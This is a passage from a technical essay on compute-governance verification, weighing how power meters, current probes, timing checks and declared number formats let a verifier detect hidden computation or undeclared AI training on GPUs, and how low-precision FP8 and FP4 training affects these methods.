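A more serious problem is that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They write that even the H100 has no sealed log that an outsider could rely on. It does have a confidential-computing mode that protects a customer's work from the machine's owner, but researchers have broken it at low cost, and NVIDIA says that advanced physical attacks are outside the mode's scope.

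Counters may be good enough for a cloud company watching its customers, but not for checking on a state that runs its own data centre.

Monfared and colleagues test a method that doesn't use the counters. The verifier sends the chip a random problem, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A chip busy with other work returns the answer late. The researchers present these timings as rough indicators of how busy a chip is, not as proofs. The verifier also can't tell from a late answer whether the other work was in BF16 or FP4.

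### What a power meter can rule out

A verifier can attach a meter to the power supply without touching the operator's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers who simulated the power-cycle detector, calculates how much hidden computation such a meter can rule out. The calculation covers the amount of computation, regardless of its kind.

The total energy is the number of operations times the cost of each, plus an overhead for cooling, idle circuits and the like:

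$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{hid}} + E_0$$

Here $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $C_{\text{hid}}$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_{\text{dec}}$ and $r_{\text{hid}}$ are their average energy per operation, and $E_0$ is the overhead. The meter measures only $E$, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can produce the same reading as many operations that each use little.

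Number format affects the energy used per operation more than anything else the researchers measured. On an A100, the NVIDIA generation before the H100, switching from FP32 to INT8 with everything else the same reduced the energy 13.5-fold. The values of the numbers being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, and where the chip kept them in memory changed it by only 4%. Voltage might account for another factor of 1.5, but the researchers could not control it and based that figure on physics. Overall, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from about 50 billion operations to more than a trillion.

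The paper's measure of hidden computation, $\beta$, is the largest number of hidden operations that the verifier can't rule out from the meter's readings, divided by the number the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format. A value of 1 means the verifier can't rule out a whole extra chip's worth of work.

Two limits determine $\beta$. If the declared work uses a share $h$ of the chip's capacity, then

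$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\;h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hid}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\max}}\,,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\;\right]$$

The left-hand limit comes from energy. The verifier knows only that a declared operation uses between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$, and must accept any energy total that the declared work alone could explain. If each operation actually used only $r_{\text{low}}$, the difference between $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ could have powered hidden work. Uncertainty about the overhead, $\Delta E_0$, adds to the energy that could have been used this way. $C_{\max}$ is the chip's capacity in the declared format. The right-hand limit comes from time, because hidden work must fit into the share $1-h$ that the declared work leaves free. The factor $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one.

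Declared FP16 work on an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden INT8 operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules each and ran up to twice as fast. With these figures, the energy limit is about $2.14h + 0.26$ and the time limit is $2(1-h)$. They cross at $h = 0.42$, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do in FP16 if it did nothing else.

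This figure is cautious because it uses the chip's advertised peak speeds and sets every unknown to the value that most helps the operator, a combination that a real run may not achieve. With measured speeds, it would be 0.91. The researchers also ran undeclared work on a chip while keeping its total energy within the honest range, and these runs hid between 0.19 and 0.41 of a chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, if the measurements are representative.

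These results cover only one model of chip. The researchers also used the chip's own energy readings, which they could trust in their own laboratory. A meter on the power supply would include cooling and conversion losses, which would loosen the bound. The researchers leave open how to extend the calculation to a data centre with thousands of chips.

### Free time in a faster format

The time limit depends directly on the number format. In the paper's example, declared FP16 work takes up half the period and the hidden work runs in INT8, which is twice as fast. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 3,120 trillion in ten seconds. If the declared work takes five of those seconds, the chip can do 5 × 624 = 3,120 trillion INT8 operations in the other five, as many as its FP16 peak for the whole period. The energy limit doesn't prevent this, since it is about 1.3 at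 $h = 0.5$.

FP4 widens the gap. On NVIDIA's GB200, FP4's peak speed is four times BF16's, so half a period of free time is enough for two full periods' worth of BF16 operations. On the GB300, where FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, half a period is enough for about three periods' worth. A100s have no FP4 units, so the paper's measurements don't show how much of this work a power meter could rule out.

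Counting operations overstates the benefit for training. At the speeds Hu measured for whole FP4 training runs, half a period of FP4 training would match about 0.7 to 1 period of BF16 training, ignoring FP4's slightly higher loss.

### What knowing the format contributes

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how far the bound falls as the verifier learns more. The figure of 1.16 applies when the verifier has already checked the declared format. Without that check, the formula has to use the full range of energy values, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, and a rough calculation then gives a $\beta$ of about 1.9. This is close to the limit of 2 that the speed of INT8 imposes even without a meter, so the power measurement is almost useless without the format check and still weak with it.

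The further steps are these. Each of the last three also keeps the conditions of the steps above it, except for the assumption about FP16:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden computation |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Also, any hidden work is in FP16 | 0.66 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
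| Also, hidden work costs as much energy as real transformer layers in INT8 | 0.071 |
| Also, the chip's overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

The drop from 1.16 to 0.66 depends on the old assumption that training uses 16-bit formats. The paper argues that hidden training of a frontier model would very likely use FP16 or BF16 because INT8 pretraining isn't viable. That is reasonable for A100s, which have neither FP8 nor FP4 units. But on an H100, the operator could train in FP8 with almost no loss of quality and get the same speedup over BF16 that INT8 gives over FP16 on an A100. The verifier could then no longer set $\gamma$ to 1. FP8 training therefore weakens power measurement too, even though a power meter doesn't detect number formats directly.

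The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 is also specific to the chip and the format. The 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which takes little energy but does no useful work. The researchers therefore measured a layer of a real language model processing real text, mostly in INT8, and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If a newer chip could do useful work in FP4 with half that energy per operation, the last two figures in the table would roughly double.

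Even 0.059 is not negligible for a large operator. If it held for every chip in a data centre with 100,000 A100s, the hidden capacity would equal 5,900 chips. Together, those chips would have about 90% of the peak 16-bit speed of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

### Rerunning the declared work

The verifier needs the model, the inputs, the software and a trusted chip to rerun work. It can then measure how much energy and time the work should take, and compare the results with those the operator reported.

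The energy measurement transfers fairly well between chips of the same type. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the ends of the energy ranges agreed to within 2% or 3%. The figure of 0.34 in the table assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the verifier's chip and the operator's. With a difference of 0.2, which might occur between different makes of chip, the figure would be about 0.54.

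The larger difficulty is the clock speed, which affects the voltage and so the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work lowers the bound only to about 1. According to the paper, no method of determining it when the operator is uncooperative is ready for use, though an antenna beside the chips might detect it.

A verifier comparing results has to use the number formats the operator declared. MXFP4 and NVFP4 round the same numbers differently, so a verifier who knew only that the operator used "FP4" could get results that differ from an honest operator's.

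Rounding also determines how closely the verifier can require results to match. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, while rounding it to E4M3 can change it by up to 6%. A matrix product with FP8 inputs will therefore typically differ from the same product with BF16 inputs by a few percent. Two BF16 runs that use FP32 sums and differ only in the order of addition usually agree to within 1%, so a tolerance of about 1% would usually be enough to distinguish BF16 from FP8 for a single matrix multiplication.

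Comparing results is harder over a whole model, because small differences grow from layer to layer. Generating text makes this worse. If two next tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ. A verifier can avoid this divergence by feeding in the operator's tokens one by one and comparing the probabilities instead of generating a new answer.

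If the verifier's chip added up FP8 products more precisely than an H800, it would not reproduce the H800's errors unless software imitated them, so the verifier would have to accept larger differences.

A loose tolerance gives the operator room to cheat. Suppose an operator declares work in BF16 but does it in FP4, and the results are close enough to pass, though a strict comparison would expose the switch. On a GB200 at peak speed, the work takes a quarter of the time it would in BF16, and the operator can use the rest for something else.

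The strictest comparison requires every bit to match. A verifier can require this if it has the same type of chip as the operator and the operator uses batch-invariant software, like DeepSeek's for DeepSeek-V4. Where an exact match isn't possible, FP16 may allow a closer one than BF16, as it did between the two engines in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

The verifier needs even more information to check declared training. FP4 recipes round gradients at random, so the verifier needs the *seed*, the starting value from which the program generates its random numbers. Without it, even a faithful rerun would produce different gradients, and so different weights. The verifier also needs a saved copy of the optimizer state and the formats in which the program stored it.

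### A declaration to be checked

Precision seems more useful to a verifier when the operator declares it than as a clue to look for. Finding FP8 arithmetic on an unknown chip tells the verifier little, since the chip could be running training or inference. But if the operator declares that a particular job ran in FP8, with particular block sizes and sums, the verifier can test that claim, and one clear mismatch is enough to justify further questions.

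A usable declaration would have to state the format and scaling of the inputs to each multiplication, how the chip adds up the products, the rounding rule and any random seeds, and the chip type and software version. When the verifier reruns a job on its own chip, it can trust that chip's counters. Nsight Compute can then show how many operations the job needs in each format the tool supports. The tool is slow, but that doesn't matter for a short sample.

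The verifier doesn't have to rerun everything. If the operator used a different format in 5% of declared jobs, and the verifier reruns $n$ jobs picked at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

With 60 jobs, this is about 95%. The calculation assumes that each rerun would reveal the wrong format and that the operator can't tell in advance which jobs the verifier will pick. The figure holds for any number of declared jobs, as long as 60 is a small part of the total.

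Confirmed formats make compute accounting more accurate, because the verifier can use them to calculate how long the declared jobs should have taken and roughly how much energy they should have used. They do not directly reveal undeclared work. An operator could declare every inference job truthfully, pass every rerun, and train another model in the remaining time. The accounting tightly limits such hidden work only if the declared jobs use nearly all of the chips' capacity.

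## Which precision cues remain in a low-precision training run

A verifier looking for an undeclared training run has no declared formats to check, so it needs a sign that the run can't easily avoid producing. Counting operations by number format won't provide one if the run uses FP8 or FP4. But low-precision training still includes some arithmetic that is of little use in inference. The candidate signs are wide-range formats for gradients, stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms, quantizing a tensor in two orientations, the format of gradient sums between chips, and the high-precision optimizer update. A good sign would be necessary for training, exclusive to it, observable, and hard to fake.

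### How a program stores and rounds gradients

Early FP8 recipes used E5M2 only for gradients, but newer recipes do at least as well with E4M3 throughout. NVIDIA's monitoring software also lists no metric for FP8, let alone separate metrics for E5M2 and E4M3.

Stochastic rounding is more specific to training, because it mainly helps with gradients and weight updates. But the main FP8 recipes don't need it, and Agrusa and colleagues replaced it with another method in four-bit training. Ding and colleagues turned off stochastic rounding in both their own software and NVIDIA's when they timed FP4 training on a consumer graphics card, because the card had no efficient instruction for it. An operator could also avoid it by going back from FP4 to FP8, which would give up an overall gain of only 9–10% by Cim and colleagues' measurements. A verifier would need the program's code or a detailed profile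 of its instructions to see stochastic rounding, and the operator controls both.

Some four-bit inference methods also use Hadamard transforms, so finding one doesn't by itself indicate training. The transforms are common in training but optional. Ding and colleagues apply them to weight gradients, to the optimizer's running averages, and inside the update itself, while Hu and colleagues trained without any and saved time. A transform of 16 numbers is also so small that it would hardly show in a total.

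### Two versions of the same tensor

Block scaling leaves a subtler trace, because the backward pass needs blocks that run in another direction. A chip can apply a block's scale once, after adding up the products, only if the block's numbers are adjacent terms in the same sum. The forward pass sums products over the values of one token, while the weight gradient is a sum over tokens. The recipe of Ding and colleagues therefore quantizes both the activations and their gradients in 1 × 16 blocks for one multiplication and in 16 × 1 blocks for another.

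An inference server only needs the forward version of the activations, so quantizing them in both directions is a fairly exclusive sign of training. But training doesn't require it. Early FP8 recipes used one scale per tensor, which works in either direction, and Rahimifar and colleagues used square blocks for both gradients and weights, with losses about 1% above BF16. A verifier would also have to inspect the code or the contents of memory to find the second version.

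### Sums of gradients between chips

In a large run, groups of chips process different pieces of text and then add up their gradients. Nemotron 3 Ultra's first instability came from doing part of this addition in BF16, so some runs seem to need FP32 sums. But inference also sends 16-bit numbers between chips, as when DeepSeek-V3's experts return their results. A verifier would need to inspect the contents of the traffic to learn the format, which encryption could prevent.

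The amount of traffic is a much better sign of training than its numerical format. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a group of 128 chips exchanges about 1.5 million times as much data with the outside in training as in inference. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit gradients would cut training traffic eightfold at most, leaving it nearly 200,000 times as large as inference traffic. Their estimate is for traffic between large groups of chips, and inference can also produce a lot of traffic within a group.

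Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise the exchange of weights and gradients in training runs on up to eight chips, for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. None of their nine readings measures traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between NVIDIA chips, so the classifier presumably detected the exchange through its effects on power and utilization.

### The optimizer update

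High precision in the weight update is a poor sign of training, but the update itself is a better one. Small models can train with BF16 weights and low-bit running averages, though nobody has shown this at frontier scale. Even when the update uses FP32, that arithmetic would barely show up in NVIDIA's readings.

Gradient-based training has to pass over all the weights it trains, whatever the number format, so this work is harder to avoid. Using fewer bits only shortens the pass, from 44 to 15 milliseconds in the earlier example of a model with 7 billion weights.

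A server reads all the weights at every decoding step, so a pass over them is not unique to training. But decoding involves little heavy arithmetic between these reads, whereas a training update follows the large multiplications of a forward and a backward pass. A server also normally writes a full set of weights only when it loads a model.

The table gathers the verdicts and adds rows for gradient traffic and for the update in any format, which don't depend on precision.

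| Cue | Necessary | Exclusive | Observable | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-range gradient format | No | Mostly | No known reading | No |
| Stochastic rounding | No | Mostly | In code or a detailed profile | No, roughly 10% of speed |
| Hadamard transforms | No | No | In code or a detailed profile | No |
| Quantizing in two orientations | No | Mostly | In code or memory | No, little or no extra loss |
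| FP32 gradient sums | In some runs | Mostly | Only inside the traffic | Some risk of instability |
| Volume of gradient traffic | In most large runs | Mostly | With a network tap | Probably |
| High-precision update | Not in small models | Mostly | Barely | Unknown at frontier scale |
| Update in any format | In gradient-based training | Mostly | In the chip's current | Yes, in tests so far |

### The update in a chip's current

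The best evidence that a verifier can detect the update comes from a September 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled its current about ten million times a second. The measurement doesn't rely on the operator's software.

The 930 recordings of ordinary work last five seconds each. They cover 25 non-AI tasks, such as sorting and plain matrix multiplication, and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model has ten recordings of inference and thirty of training. The training recordings are divided equally among full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and gradient accumulation (which processes several batches before each update).

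The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that classifies by vote. It first classifies the work as AI or not, then classifies AI work as training or inference. On models absent from its training data, it was right 97% of the time, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. None of its 30 features depends on the absolute size of the current, so it relies on the current's rhythm and shape.

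Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update is the most recognisable part of training. Memory speed limits it, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the current dips. The phases of training differ most at frequencies below 200 hertz, where one cycle lasts at least 5 milliseconds. A 15-millisecond update is slow enough to fall in that range, so it should still be visible. The detector also doesn't need a very fast probe, since its accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples per second.

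Each inference recording used the same model and batch size as the training recordings, which made the test harder because the detector couldn't rely on differences in size. But the test was also easier than real use, because the inference recordings contain only prefill. A real server also decodes, so it mixes heavy arithmetic with long stretches limited by memory, which is more like the pattern of a training step.

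Kimpson later fitted two detectors to the same recordings, one using only ordinary workloads and the other also using disguised training, and tested both on another model. Neither flagged decoding as training, but the second flagged every window of prefill, compared with 2.4% for the first. Kimpson used a different measuring setup and didn't fully reproduce the published accuracy, so the result may exaggerate the problem. Still, a detector that is right 97% of the time on one set of recordings may do much worse on another server.

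#### Larger runs and other optimizers

A single-chip test may also make the update look more prominent than it is in a frontier run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and was trained on 2,048 chips. If the chips share the update equally, each handles about 330 million weights. Updating them takes about 2 milliseconds in conventional formats and 0.7 milliseconds in low precision, at the memory speed of the earlier example. The rest of the step takes at least 4 seconds per chip, even at the H100's peak FP8 speed.

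So dividing the weights among chips shortens the update far more than lowering the precision does. A probe sampling at megahertz rates could resolve a 2-millisecond dip, but the dip would be a tiny part of the recording. A large run also has other quiet periods, when chips wait for gradients or new weights, and these may be easier to find.

Faster multiplications, by contrast, make the update a larger share of the step. In the larger of two tests by Ding and colleagues, on four blocks with about 1.4 billion weights, the share rose from 2.6% in BF16 to 4.3% with FP4 multiplications and four-bit averages. With FP4 multiplications and the slower BF16 update, the share would have been about 6%. A run that uses FP4 only for its multiplications could therefore be easier to recognise by its update than a BF16 run.

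With an optimizer such as Muon or Root, the update may not cause a dip, because much of it consists of matrix multiplications. Ding and colleagues still used Adam in their tests of Root for the embedding, the output head and some smaller sets of weights, so part of the update remained limited by memory. A detector trained only on Adam's dip could have trouble with such a run, though it could learn the new pattern.

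### Detection from slower readings

A verifier can also recognise training without detecting the update. Rahman and Tajdari (June 2026) read nine standard measurements from the chip once a second while running 162 different workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for about 117 GPU-hours in total. Their classifier, also a random forest, used 30-second windows and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. None of the measurements records number formats, and a 44-millisecond update is far too short to stand out in readings a second apart.

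It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, higher than the 19 in the earlier made-up example of a precision cue that works well. If 5% of chip-hours are training, 63% of the flagged hours would be training. The ratio could be lower in a real data centre because the mix of work would be different.

The classifier was also more than 99% accurate on GPU models it hadn't been trained on, when Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine models out of the training data in turn. But the method relies on readings that the operator's software could forge, so using it on an adversary's chips would require tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't yet exist in a deployable form.

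Lower precision would reduce some of the readings, such as memory use. However, the stage that separates training from inference uses only the shape and timing of the readings, not their absolute levels. This should make it less sensitive to a change of format, although FP8 also changes the timing.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simpler measure, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves. On an H100, 101 of 286 inference setups fell within the range for training. The ratio doubles if every number takes half as many bits and the operations stay the same, so quantizing a model can move inference into or out of the training range without changing what the model does.

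#### The rhythm of a whole data centre

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues proposed detecting training from the power supplied to a whole data centre. In each step of a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients. Power is about 30% lower during the exchange than during the computation, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. The rate can drift as chips heat up or slow down, so their detector searches for a cycle whose frequency changes gradually.

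In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of training that the operator did not try to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs only two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The simulation takes its training pattern from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and had no recordings from a real data centre to check the results against.

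The simulation doesn't model number formats, though they would affect the length of each phase. Suppose a step has 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 seconds of gradient exchange. If FP8 makes the computing 1.5 times as fast, and sending gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 halves the exchange time, the step takes 0.62 seconds. The cycle remains but repeats 1.6 times a second instead of once. That is close to the top of the simulation's search range, 0.3 to 1.7 times a second, so a verifier watching low-precision runs might need to search higher frequencies.

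The method doesn't depend on the optimizer update. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a load that computes gradients without updating any weights and another that discards its updates. Three classifiers for power recordings labelled both as training at least 97% of the time. They also labelled inference as training at least that often when its requests arrived in a regular cycle, so a regular rhythm in power use can come from inference too.

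#### Departures from declared work

In November 2026, Kimpson tried a detector that builds on the idea of checking chips against recordings of permitted work. It learns how declared work appears in a chip's electrical current and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of AI training.

On a single H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 complete training episodes that Kimpson placed among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is very uncertain.

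The model had only 168 million weights. At the H200's memory speed, a conventional update of those weights would take about a millisecond, less than the 2 milliseconds over which the detector averages the current. So the detector probably didn't need the update to show up as a separate dip. It also flagged runs that discard every update. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training.

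The check depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prefill. With recordings from one day, it flagged 29% of the decoding on other days. Letting training into the recordings is more dangerous, because the detector can then miss training without raising any false alarms. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and test the detector on work they know to be training.

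If an honest operator moves a server from BF16 to FP8, the server does the same work with different timing and a different balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. The detector might flag this as undeclared work, so the verifier would have to make new recordings whenever the declared formats change. Kimpson didn't test whether a change of format causes such false alarms.

#### Disguised training

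Detection is less reliable when the operator disguises training in a way the detector wasn't trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught between 48% and 100% of recordings with such disguises, or at least 98% with an added check for the update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests of unfamiliar disguises, the average detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the type.

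### Which formats the studies used

None of these studies reports a training run in FP8 or FP4. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson don't state the format of their training runs. Rahman and Tajdari mention FP32 training as the reference for their count of operations per byte, but don't give the format of the runs behind the 98.2%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated recordings, so it has no number formats to report.

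*FLOP around and find out*, a forum post, estimates the size of training runs on two V100s, an old generation of NVIDIA chips, from their power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. The best estimates used all three and had a median error of 10.4%, compared with 12.9% for estimates from power alone. All the runs used FP16, and the post notes that a change of precision might make the estimator less accurate. If a run used less energy per operation than the calibration runs, an estimate from power alone would be too low. Based on the minimum energies measured on an A100, an INT8 run would appear to be about two thirds of its actual size.

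Gargiulo and Kulp may not have used conventional updates for every model in their H200 experiments. Full mixed-precision training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight, so an H200's 141 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with at most 8.8 billion weights, and fewer once activations are counted. Only the six smallest of the seventeen models they fine-tuned are below that size. The largest, with 21 billion weights, would have needed 336 gigabytes. They write that each full fine-tuning step fitted in the chip's memory, which leaves less than 7 bytes per weight for that model. So they probably used fewer bits or less optimizer state for the larger models.

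The tests behind the 97% accuracy may therefore already include some low-precision updates. But no test compares the same model with updates at different precisions, so the effect of low-bit updates on detection is untested.

### An experiment on low-bit updates

Such a test would be fairly simple. A researcher could take one model and one chip and change only the number formats. The H200 has no FP4 units, so a Blackwell chip such as the B200 would be a better choice. The multiplications could run in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. Each could be combined with four kinds of Adam update:

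- FP32 master weights and FP32 running averages;
- BF16 weights with an eight-bit rounding error and eight-bit averages;
- BF16 weights with stochastic rounding and eight-bit averages;
- BF16 weights with four-bit averages.

That makes twelve combinations. With ten recordings of each, as in the H200 study, the current measurements would take ten minutes per model, plus setup time for each run. A few more recordings with Muon would show how much the optimizer matters compared with the format.

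The researcher should first measure the length and depth of the dip. In the timings by Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, the low-precision Adam update was only 8% to 29% shorter, although counting bytes suggests it should be about two-thirds shorter. If the dip shortens by similar amounts on the new chip, the effect on detection is likely to be small. Depth matters too because FP8 and FP4 may change the power the chip draws during the rest of the step.

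The researcher would next measure how often a detector trained only on conventional runs recognises low-precision runs at a fixed false-alarm rate. They would then leave one format at a time out of the training data, much as Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time. If a detector misses FP4 runs at first but catches them after training on FP8 runs, a verifier can solve the problem by collecting more varied examples. If it still misses them, low precision has hidden a cue that the detector needs.

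The inference recordings have to use the same formats as the training runs. Otherwise the detector might appear to recognise training when it has only learned to separate FP4 from BF16. The recordings should also include ordinary serving, with prefill and decoding mixed together, because a short memory-bound dip is most likely to be misread in that setting.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test on eight or more chips, with the optimizer state split among them. Each chip then has a shorter update and spends part of the step exchanging gradients, as in a large run. Recording each chip's current alongside the whole machine's power would show whether the update is still visible from outside.
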